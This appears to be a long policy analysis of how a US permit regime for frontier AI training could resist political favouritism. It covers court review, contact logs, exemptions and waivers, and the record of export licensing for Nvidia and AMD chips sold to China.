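If the agency refuses the permit, the developer's appeal will depend on what a judge can see. Federal agencies must generally give reasons for refusing an application, and judges may uphold a refusal only for those reasons, even if government lawyers later think of better ones. A closed record gives stronger protection because it limits officials to the evidence in the case file, which the applicant can read and answer. If officials refused the permit because a senator telephoned, they would have to justify the refusal with the file's evidence on the developer's security plan.

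Contact rules help a judge learn about the telephone call. They would also cover companies, which often lobby in person. David Ellison, the head of Skydance, met Carr in July 2025 to argue for his merger, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The FCC generally allows such meetings if the company files a summary. When Congress requires a decision on the record after a hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act forbids private discussions of the merits between decision-makers and interested outsiders. An official who has one must put it on the public record.

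A federal appeals court applied this ban to the White House in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993). A committee of senior officials had voted to allow 13 timber sales in Oregon despite the danger to the northern spotted owl. Press reports said the White House had summoned at least three members and pressured them. The court held that neither the president nor his staff may privately lobby officials who are deciding a formal case, rejecting the government's argument that the president could not be an outsider to his own administration.

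Government lawyers can make that argument more strongly after *Trump v. Slaughter*. But in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a foundation of the president's power to dismiss officials, the Supreme Court accepted that there may be individual cases he cannot properly influence, even if he can dismiss the official afterwards. Logging contacts is also easier to defend than banning them, because it leaves the president free to give instructions. A permit law should therefore require decisions on the record and a log of every contact about an application, including contacts with the White House and Congress.

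### Proving political influence

To have a decision overturned because of political pressure, a challenger must show both that the pressure was meant to make the official decide on irrelevant grounds and that it affected the decision. Political interest alone is not enough. A federal appeals court set out this test in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). Ten years earlier, the same court had ruled on a bridge over the Potomac in *D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe*. A congressman had held back money for Washington's subway until the government agreed to build the bridge. The court told the transport secretary to decide again on the merits, without regard to anything Congress had not made relevant.

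The second part is difficult, because an official will usually have a respectable reason ready. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) gives challengers some help. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. Five justices rejected this reason, which Chief Justice Roberts called contrived. But Roberts also wrote that a decision is not unlawful just because an administration's political priorities influenced it, and that judges should look beyond the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith.

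The developer's most useful evidence would be a log showing a call from the White House the day before the refusal, and a file showing how the agency had treated similar applicants. The developer could rely on these records only if the law required officials to keep them and allowed a judge to see them.

The best example of a successful challenge is the dispute over Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. In 2001 campaigners petitioned the FDA to let women buy it without a prescription. Federal auditors later found that the agency had handled a related application from the manufacturer in an unusual way, partly because the directors who would normally have signed the refusal disagreed with it. In 2009 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, found overwhelming evidence of political pressure and ordered the FDA to reconsider. President Obama had just taken office and chosen new leaders for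 the agency, so Korman trusted them to decide fairly.

The FDA took almost three more years to rule on the petition, as Korman recounts in *Tummino v. Hamburg*. In December 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed with her scientists that a one-pill version was safe for all ages. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered her to refuse the application anyway. Sebelius said that the studies did not cover the youngest girls who could become pregnant, and Obama publicly supported her. In April 2013 Korman ordered the FDA to grant the petition. In another order in May, Korman (2013) called Sebelius's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent".

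The government gave up its appeal in June 2013, twelve years after the petition, according to JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013). Korman could win this argument because Hamburg had published her scientists' conclusion before carrying out the order. If she had quietly changed it, he would have had much less evidence. The pressure came from both parties, with a Republican White House responsible for the first interference and a Democratic cabinet secretary for the second.

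### Where courts cannot help

An AI developer could not wait twelve years, because its planned model would be obsolete within two. Disney got its injunction against the FCC quickly, about three months after suing, but a developer losing $4.8 million a day would lose more than $400 million in that time. A judge can order an agency to stop delaying, but this usually produces only a decision, which may be a denial. Congress could shorten the process by sending appeals directly to an appeals court and setting a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

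A company that wins on the law may still get no compensation. When the Vullo case returned to the appeals court, the judges ruled in July 2025 that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes their explanation that the link between her enforcement against the insurers and the gun group's rights was too indirect. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in February 2026, eight years after the events.

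Officials might also rely on secret evidence, such as intelligence reports of foreign spies inside the developer's data centre. A judge can read such reports in private, but the company cannot answer evidence it has never seen, and judges are reluctant to second-guess intelligence agencies. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. An AI permit law could add a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the developer's side. Congress has ruled out most court review of export licences for chips.

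Courts are least useful when the government grants an approval it should have refused. A person can sue in federal court only over a concrete personal injury, and a risk that everyone shares is rarely enough. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge by doctors to relaxed rules for an abortion drug, because the rules did not injure them. A citizen who sued out of fear of a badly secured AI model would probably fail for the same reason.

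A rival developer might have a better chance of challenging a permit in court, since the Supreme Court let an existing radio station appeal against a new competitor's licence in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). But an AI company might hesitate to offend an agency that will soon decide on its own application, or to argue for stricter standards that it would then have to meet. Congress could let outsiders contest a permit before an appeals board inside the agency, because the rule about concrete injury binds only the courts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already lets people contest proposed reactors at hearings, but it generally expects them to live within about 50 miles. An AI permit body would need some other way to decide who can object, since a dangerous model could harm people anywhere.

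## Exemptions and waivers

Most permit laws offer ways around the ordinary permit process, and its criteria, deadlines and appeals only matter to companies that have to go through it. An exemption excuses a whole class of projects in advance, while a waiver excuses one applicant from a rule that still binds everyone else. If officials can grant waivers freely, it hardly matters how strict the rest of the law is, because companies will focus on getting a waiver instead of meeting its requirements.

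Suppose ten developers want to train large models and nine can meet the law's safety conditions, so only one needs a waiver. Congress then tightens the conditions until only two can meet them, but lets the secretary waive them "in the national interest". The number of developers who depend on the secretary's goodwill rises from one to eight, even though the law looks much stricter.

### Military and intelligence work

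The armed forces have the strongest case for an exemption. A civilian regulator that reviewed their training runs would learn military secrets and could delay a weapon the country needed.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments or companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so if an army lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

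This test suits a law that mostly regulates the sale and use of AI systems, which outsiders can sometimes observe. Before training, however, a model's purpose is whatever the developer says it is, and the same general model could be used to plan air strikes or write advertisements. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An exemption for defence contractors would therefore have covered four of the companies that a training permit is mainly meant to regulate. A defence secretary could also help an allied company by declaring its next training run a military project, and the public would not find out because the project would be secret.

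A narrower exemption could cover only models that nobody outside the government may use. The defence secretary would sign off on each run and report it to the congressional committees that already handle secret programmes. Any later civilian use would need an ordinary permit, but by then the company would have a finished model and a strong reason to press for approval.

### Laboratories, universities and open models

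An exemption for government laboratories would spare them a second approval, since they already work under federal supervision. But private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and AI companies work with the laboratories. A developer could bring a commercial run under the exemption by inviting a laboratory to take part. The law could prevent this by making the exemption depend on who keeps the model afterwards. A company that can sell the model should need a permit.

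Few universities could afford a training run large enough to need a permit, though they ask for exemptions because they publish their work and cannot afford many lawyers. If chips cost $2 an hour and each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million in computing, and even one of 10^25 costs about $14 million. An academic exemption at those levels would mostly attract companies that had partnered with a professor. The EU exempts models that developers build and use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, so the exemption at least does not cover a model that later becomes a commercial product.

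Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let outsiders study them and help small firms compete with the largest developers. But a developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them, so a dangerous open model is harder to deal with than a dangerous closed one. An exemption for open models would also rely on a promise made before training. A company could use it to avoid the permit and then decide to keep its model private. The EU exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, but not from its main safety duties if the model poses systemic risk, which it presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. A similar approach seems about right for a training permit.

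### Old runs and emergencies

It would be unfair to make a company stop a run that was lawful when it began, so a law may exempt existing runs. But if the exemption covers any run "begun" before the law takes effect, developers will start runs early and keep adding to them. Legislators could also choose a cutoff date just after a favoured company's launch. For general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, the EU gave developers two years to comply instead of a permanent exemption. A training law could also limit its exemption by covering only the computing that a developer had registered by a date before the bill appeared.

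Emergency waivers are hard to justify for training. If hackers were attacking hospitals, the government would need a model that week, but a frontier run takes months. Releasing an existing model early might help, but that requires a waiver of the release permit. A training waiver would be more useful in a long crisis, such as a war, but long crises are easy to declare. A president who regards competition with China as an emergency could justify waiving the training permit for every run.

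### Tariff exclusions and campaign donations

The best quantitative evidence on political favouritism in waivers comes from tariffs. When the first Trump administration taxed Chinese imports from 2018, it let companies ask the US Trade Representative, the president's trade office, to exclude particular products. The office said it would consider whether the tariff harmed American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether campaign donations also affected its decisions.

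Companies filed 52,747 requests. The researchers analysed the 7,015 that came from publicly traded firms with complete data. The office approved 14.6% of these. The researchers estimated how the chance of approval varied with each firm's lobbying and with donations by its political action committee, a fund that collects money from a firm's managers and staff. They scaled both measures by the firm's assets. Both came from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so firms probably had not donated to win exclusions. The researchers also controlled for the firm's size and finances, its industry, the type of product and the official criteria.

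The table shows the estimated effect of raising each kind of spending by one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ.

| Higher spending on | Change in chance of approval | Chance for an average request |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points | 18.5% |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points | 11.2% |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points | 16.8% |

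The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing result. Lobbying might help because it gives officials useful information about a product, but it is hard to see why a past donation to the other party would make a product less deserving. The effects were larger when the money went to senators, especially those on influential committees. An approval raised a firm's share price by about half a percent over five days, worth about $51 million to the median firm.

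The official criteria still mattered more than politics. Products on a list of China's strategic industries almost never won an exclusion, regardless of which firm applied. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending added a net 94 approvals to the roughly 930 that firms would have received without it. The net figure understates the distortion because some firms gained approvals while others lost them.

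The study covers only one administration and leaves out private companies, and no statistical test can show that an official looked up a firm's donations before deciding. The researchers repeated the analysis without Republican-leaning states, and with controls for jobs and exposure to political risk. The donation results held up, but the lobbying result became statistically insignificant in several of these tests. The researchers also found no advantage for firms that gave to Trump's inauguration, which is surprising if officials were simply rewarding gifts to the president.

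### The steel exclusions

The Commerce Department ran a separate exclusion process for steel and aluminium tariffs. It posted requests online and let American producers object, and the department's inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of these requests and found no link between political spending and approval. They credit the greater openness and oversight, which is plausible, but Commerce approved about 89% of the requests in this sample, so applicants also had much less need of a favour.

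The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months. None had an official record of what was discussed. Officials reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although the rules allowed no appeals. The auditors found no evidence that officials reversed any of these approvals. Officials also changed a criterion for screening requests within days of hearing from an objector, and the auditors found no sign that applicants knew about the conversation.

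A fuller audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 115 requests that had drawn objections. In 67 of them, staff had not documented why they thought American producers could supply the product. Senior officials could change a recommendation without recording the reason. In one case, two experts supported an exclusion for steel pipe, but the department recommended refusing it and officials could not explain why.

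These findings don't necessarily contradict the donation study, which measured applicants' donations. The undocumented contacts that worried the auditors most came from objectors, the American metal producers who wanted exclusions refused. If those producers had influence, the study would probably miss it. An AI waiver process could have the same weakness, since a developer's rivals would have good reason to lobby against its waiver. The contact log should therefore cover rivals as well as applicants and politicians.

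### Clean-air exemptions by email

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a factory or power plant from limits on toxic pollution for up to two years at a time. The president must find that the necessary technology is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used this power before 2025, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions.

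In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to request exemptions by email before the end of the month. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* warned that a request "does not entitle the submitter to an exemption", but the White House seems to have refused few. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) reported that Trump had exempted 202 facilities by October 2026. They included coal plants, chemical factories and businesses that sterilise medical equipment with a gas that causes cancer.

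Emails obtained by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, show how loosely the White House read the two conditions. A Pennsylvania power plant that uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin asked for relief "for the security of the United States" and got it 11 days later. Another exemption went to an Alabama plant that may not exist. The White House said that President Biden's rules required technology that did not exist, but several utilities had publicly said they were already installing controls to comply. EPA's air-quality experts played no meaningful part in the decisions.

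Nearly everyone who asked for an exemption seems to have received one, so the exemptions look more like deregulation than a way to punish opponents. But when two trade groups asked for a single exemption for about 640 companies, the administration decided that each company had to ask for itself. Handling requests this way lets a president treat each exemption as a favour to that company, even if he grants nearly all of them at first.

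### Refineries between administrations

Small oil refineries can ask EPA to exempt them from the requirement to blend biofuels into their petrol or buy credits instead. They have to show "disproportionate economic hardship", which the law does not define. EPA granted 7 petitions for 2015 and 35 for 2017, after Trump took office. In 2022 the Biden administration denied 105, including 31 for 2018 that the Trump administration had granted. It argued that refineries pass the cost on to their customers and so do not suffer this hardship. Courts overturned many of these denials. In August 2025 the second Trump administration decided 175 petitions, granting 63 full exemptions and 77 half exemptions.

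These decisions mostly reflect different views of what counts as hardship, and each administration applied its view to nearly all the refineries at once. That is less worrying than favouring a donor, but companies still had to guess who would win the next election. The law also considers the size of the refinery rather than its owner, so a refinery owned by a very large oil company can qualify as small. A hardship waiver for small AI developers should also count the resources of their investors and partners, or a large company could use the waiver by training through a small affiliate.

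### Designing a waiver

A statute can guard against political pressure by listing the only grounds for an exemption. The list works better if its conditions are facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the government keeps the only copy of the model. The Clean Air Act set two conditions for exemptions but left the president to decide whether they were met, and one of them was national security, which can cover almost anything. In court, the administration argues that the groups challenging exemptions granted under the Act have no right to sue.

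Officials may also bypass the list. Another part of the Clean Air Act lets California set its own vehicle standards if EPA grants a waiver. EPA can refuse on only three grounds, and only after giving the chance for a public hearing. In 2025 EPA sent Congress three waivers that were already in force and described them as "rules", so that a simple majority in the Senate could cancel them. Congress passed resolutions cancelling them, and Trump signed the resolutions that June. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers* reports that in September 2026 a judge stopped EPA from doing the same with four more waivers, but left Congress free to act.

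Companies can stretch definitions too. One issue in a lawsuit over a gas plant that powers an xAI data centre in Mississippi is whether turbines on flatbed trailers are "mobile sources", which don't need the permit that a fixed plant does. The court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026). An AI law that exempted "research clusters" or "pilot runs" would invite similar arguments.

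Expiry dates have a mixed record. The clean-air exemptions last two years, but the administration repealed the stricter mercury rule for coal plants during that time, which made their relief permanent. Steel exclusions generally lasted a year, and refineries petition for each year separately. Requiring frequent renewal stops an old favour from lasting for ever, but it also brings the company back to ask for another. A training waiver should cover one run, expire when that run ends, and not be renewable.

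Publishing names and reasons makes abuse easier to discover but may not stop it. The trade office published its decisions, which made the donation study possible but did not prevent the favouritism. Investors seem to have anticipated the advantage of firms that had donated to Republicans. Trump's clean-air proclamations named the plants, though with misspellings, and gave only general reasons. The reasons for an AI waiver should explain why the developer qualifies and how its case differs from earlier refusals.

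A cap limits how much officials can waive. American car-safety law lets regulators exempt a manufacturer from some standards if its design is equally safe, but for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, received such an exemption in 2020 on the condition that it report on how the vehicles performed. A cap on the number of AI waivers would be a less precise limit, because one training run can matter more than thousands of cars. If ten developers were competing for two waivers a year, each waiver would also be valuable. It may be better to cap the size of an exempt run, for example at twice the threshold.

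An exemption should also leave basic safety duties in place. Ameren, which owns an exempted coal plant in Missouri, says it still follows the older limits on mercury, according to KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026). An exempt AI developer could likewise be excused from waiting for permission but still required to notify the government, test the model for dangerous abilities and protect its weights. This would make a waiver less valuable to the company and a mistaken waiver less harmful.

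Finally, exemptions could require a second body's consent. Advice alone is not enough. The EPA must consult the Energy Department about exempting refineries, but in 2019 it fully exempted some for which the department had recommended only half an exemption. In April 2026, two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff, proposed requiring Congress's consent for each clean-air exemption. But companies can seek special favours from Congress too, as earlier research cited by Fotak and colleagues found they did when it granted tariff relief through its own bills.

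Requiring a second signature on an ordinary permit makes it easier to block a political opponent. This is less of a problem for a waiver, because a developer that is refused one can still apply for the permit. Congress can therefore safely make waivers hard to get, as long as a careful developer can realistically meet the ordinary conditions. If those conditions are nearly impossible to meet, the waiver becomes the only way to train a model, and refusing it has the same effect as a ban.

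## Export licences for AI chips

Export licences are the only form of government approval for AI compute that the United States already uses. A company can buy any number of AI chips for domestic use without approval, but it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send advanced chips to China and dozens of other countries. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export the most capable chips to China, so any licence it granted for them was in effect an exception to a near ban. Export licences show how officials and companies behave when one office controls access to compute. They are an imperfect guide to a training permit because they also involve bargaining with foreign governments.

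### From application to the president

*Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on processing licences, gives staff nine days from when an application is entered in the bureau's electronic system to ask for missing information, decide the case themselves or refer it to other departments. The departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. If they disagree, the dispute can go through three committees and then to the president.

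| Step | Who acts | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS staff | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair decides after hearing the departments | 14 |
| Time to appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of a dissenting department | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 |
| Time to appeal | The head of a dissenting department | 5 |
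| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair | 11 |
| Time to appeal to the president | The head of a dissenting department | 5 |
| Total | | 90 |

The time limit for a licence decision pauses while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) waits for the exporter's answers, checks the buyer or seeks assurances from a foreign government. Under the regulation, the exporter does not automatically get the licence if officials miss the deadline. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said the licensing process for its recent sales to China took more than half a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

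The president can dismiss the head of every department that votes on a licence, so the votes are not fully independent. A department that opposes a sale must also keep objecting, and the dispute ends if its secretary, to avoid annoying the White House, does not sign the next appeal. Earlier in the process, BIS treats a department that sends no reasoned recommendation within 30 days as having no objection.

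An exporter has some protection when BIS plans to refuse a licence. BIS must tell it the legal basis and, where national security allows, the specific considerations behind the refusal, and the exporter then has 20 days to respond. But BIS can revoke a licence without notice, so a company has reason to stay on good terms with officials even after it gets a licence.

Congress wrote little of this procedure into law. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* section requires quick decisions, the participation of appropriate agencies and reasons for a refusal. The committees come from *Executive Order 12981*, which President Clinton (1995) issued under emergency powers. The statute, as GovInfo prints it, adds only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with that order. This statement is not binding, so a president could probably change most of the steps in the table without a vote in Congress.

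### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It let companies sell chips fairly freely to 18 allies and partners, capped the computing power that most other countries could buy, and kept the strict limits on adversaries. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, praises the decision and argues that Biden's controls had encouraged Chinese chipmakers to develop alternatives.

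Officials chose not to enforce the rule against any exporter, rather than exempting a favoured firm, so an ordinary change in policy is enough to explain the decision. But it replaced caps that buyers could look up in advance with negotiations over individual sales.

An unexplained freeze on licences earlier that year is harder to judge. More than a dozen former officials, industry representatives and trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that BIS had not said what its new leaders were looking for. One former senior official asked the Senate Banking Committee to investigate. Officials can hurt exporters with a freeze without refusing a single licence. But new administrations often pause decisions while they review policy, and nothing suggests that officials used this freeze to single out a critic.

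In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within Biden's export limits. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Officials reversed the ban in July. Commerce began issuing licences in August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Star, *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. Within days Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable chip in China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

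Officials had already assured Nvidia in July that it would get the licences, so the timing does not prove that the meeting produced them. The administration also described the reversal as part of a wider trade deal with China, which had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. A president may legitimately trade one country's concession for another's, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some members of Congress objected to negotiating export controls with China.

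The 15% payment is much harder to justify. If the H20 would strengthen China's armed forces, paying the Treasury does nothing to prevent that, and if the chip would not, the government had no security reason to hold up the sale. Officials were exchanging a licence for money that had nothing to do with the licence's purpose, though the money was for the public and not for a politician. The arrangement also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

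### The H200 and a draft for the whole world

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the US government would take 25%. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that sales to China were also capped at half the quantity sold in the United States.

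The administration had policy reasons for the change. It argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), though the H200 was one generation behind the Blackwell chips that Nvidia was then selling. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes officials who hoped that limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Reasonable people disagree about whether that would work. Most of the January conditions relate to real security or supply problems.

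Freedom Bunker, reposting another outlet's reporting, alleges that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the officials writing the rules that he had met Trump and that "He wants this to go fast". If this is accurate, the company was passing the president's wishes to the officials responsible for setting its licence conditions. It would not show that they weakened any condition as a result.

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that US officials had drafted a rule requiring permission for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips, to any country. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, the requirements would depend on the number of chips, counted in GB300s, a recent Nvidia model. Orders of up to 1,000 would get a simplified review. Larger orders would need clearance before the company applied for a licence, and might involve inspections.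 If one company wanted to run 200,000 in one country, that country's government would have to negotiate with Washington and commit to investing in American AI infrastructure.

These steps are far apart when one converts them into training runs. Assume that each chip does 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and that the cluster runs at 40% utilisation:

1,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^18 FLOP per second

200,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second

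The smaller cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, while the larger one would need about six days. Examining the larger cluster more closely makes sense, but the draft would also have given officials the most freedom to ask for unrelated favours where the buyer had the most to lose. The investment requirement resembles a senator's demand for a data centre in his state, except that a foreign government pays. Its defenders could reply that presidents have always combined trade and security in dealing with other countries.

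The draft had evidently not become a worldwide system by November 2026. That month BIS issued an interim rule adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. These additions would have been unnecessary if every country were already covered. The rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

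### What the licence records show

Licence files are normally confidential. In December 2025 two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, demanded information about the H200 decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, 2025). The public saw detailed records only on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the same law to release them.

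Companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By May 11 BIS had approved 879,868, about 26%, in 21 applications. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records still marked the approved orders as "not shipped". In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping them.

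About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. This raises the question of how Commerce satisfied itself that the chips would not help China's armed forces, although selling chips to a listed company is not automatically illegal, and the Pentagon may not have listed all four by the time BIS decided. Chris McGuire, a former official, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Commerce replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which it says adds significant security requirements.

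Mast also alleges that two other companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, are fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. It is not clear that BIS approved any sales through them.

The approvals look more like a general decision to reopen the Chinese market than a favour to Nvidia over its competitor, although Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips and a similar number of AMD chips for Tencent or its subsidiaries, and did much the same for ByteDance. AMD received a larger allowance than Nvidia for Didi, a ride-hailing company. The recurring figure of 75,000 suggests a standard limit for each supplier and customer. The records do not rule out that Nvidia's lobbying led to the general decision, which also benefited AMD.

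### Megaspeed and the investigations of Commerce

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed might have passed the chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

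Commerce and the Justice Department say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities that June. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list the same month, and Justice later took over the criminal case. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out that the departments' joint statement, issued on November 17, 2026, announced no charges. Six days later Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply it.

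The dispute is about what happened between the visit and the listing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, accuses the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated security warnings.

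If officials held back because a well-connected company called, they would have been helping a favoured firm by not enforcing the rules. An ordinary explanation is that prosecutors often ask other agencies not to act publicly while they gather evidence. That explanation is weaker here than usual, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June visit. A listing also depends on someone starting the process. The rules on CustomsMobile require the departments to vote within 30 days after their committee's chair circulates a proposal, but the 30 days don't start until then.

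House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions. The Times also reported that a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, will operate a Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* repeats that allegation alongside the joint statement, which credits Lutnick's department with excellent work. A financial interest is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that Lutnick changed a decision because of it.

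The case became a political scandal in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair and reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, though the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him. Trump's intervention makes it harder to believe that his officials treat Nvidia like any other applicant.

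### Limited court review and the ban on export taxes

Most of these licensing decisions would be hard to challenge in court even with better evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment on new rules and let judges overturn arbitrary decisions. An exporter can appeal a refusal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security.

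Judges can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their legal powers. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce could not put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company could not identify a clear and mandatory limit that Commerce had broken. If officials punished a chipmaker for its chief executive's opinions, the company could make the free-speech argument that Disney made against the FCC, but it would need evidence from an agency whose files are mostly secret.

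Congress had sensible reasons for the exemption, since export decisions often depend on intelligence and a shipment cannot be recalled if a judge wrongly permits it. Congress might be tempted to put training permits under export law for the same reasons. Developers would then lose most of the court protection that a permit system needs, even against refusals that had nothing to do with intelligence.

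The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the harbour services the exporter used. A 15% share of revenue also depends on value, so it would probably fail if a court regarded it as a tax on goods leaving a state. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids fees for considering a licence application.

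The government could defend the H20 payment by arguing that it was not a tax, because the companies agreed to it. It could also argue that chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China were never exported from an American state.

The H200 arrangement avoids the problem differently. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and they come to the United States for inspection before going on to China. The inspection has a security purpose, but it also makes the chips imports, which allows the government to collect a 25% import duty on them. A court might accept this, since the Constitution allows import duties. It might also ask why the January tariff exempted chips for American data centres and so applied to little except chips bound for other countries.

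These questions may never reach a judge. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious challengers, but they have little reason to sue the government while they want more licences from it.

### Congressional control under the AI OVERWATCH Act

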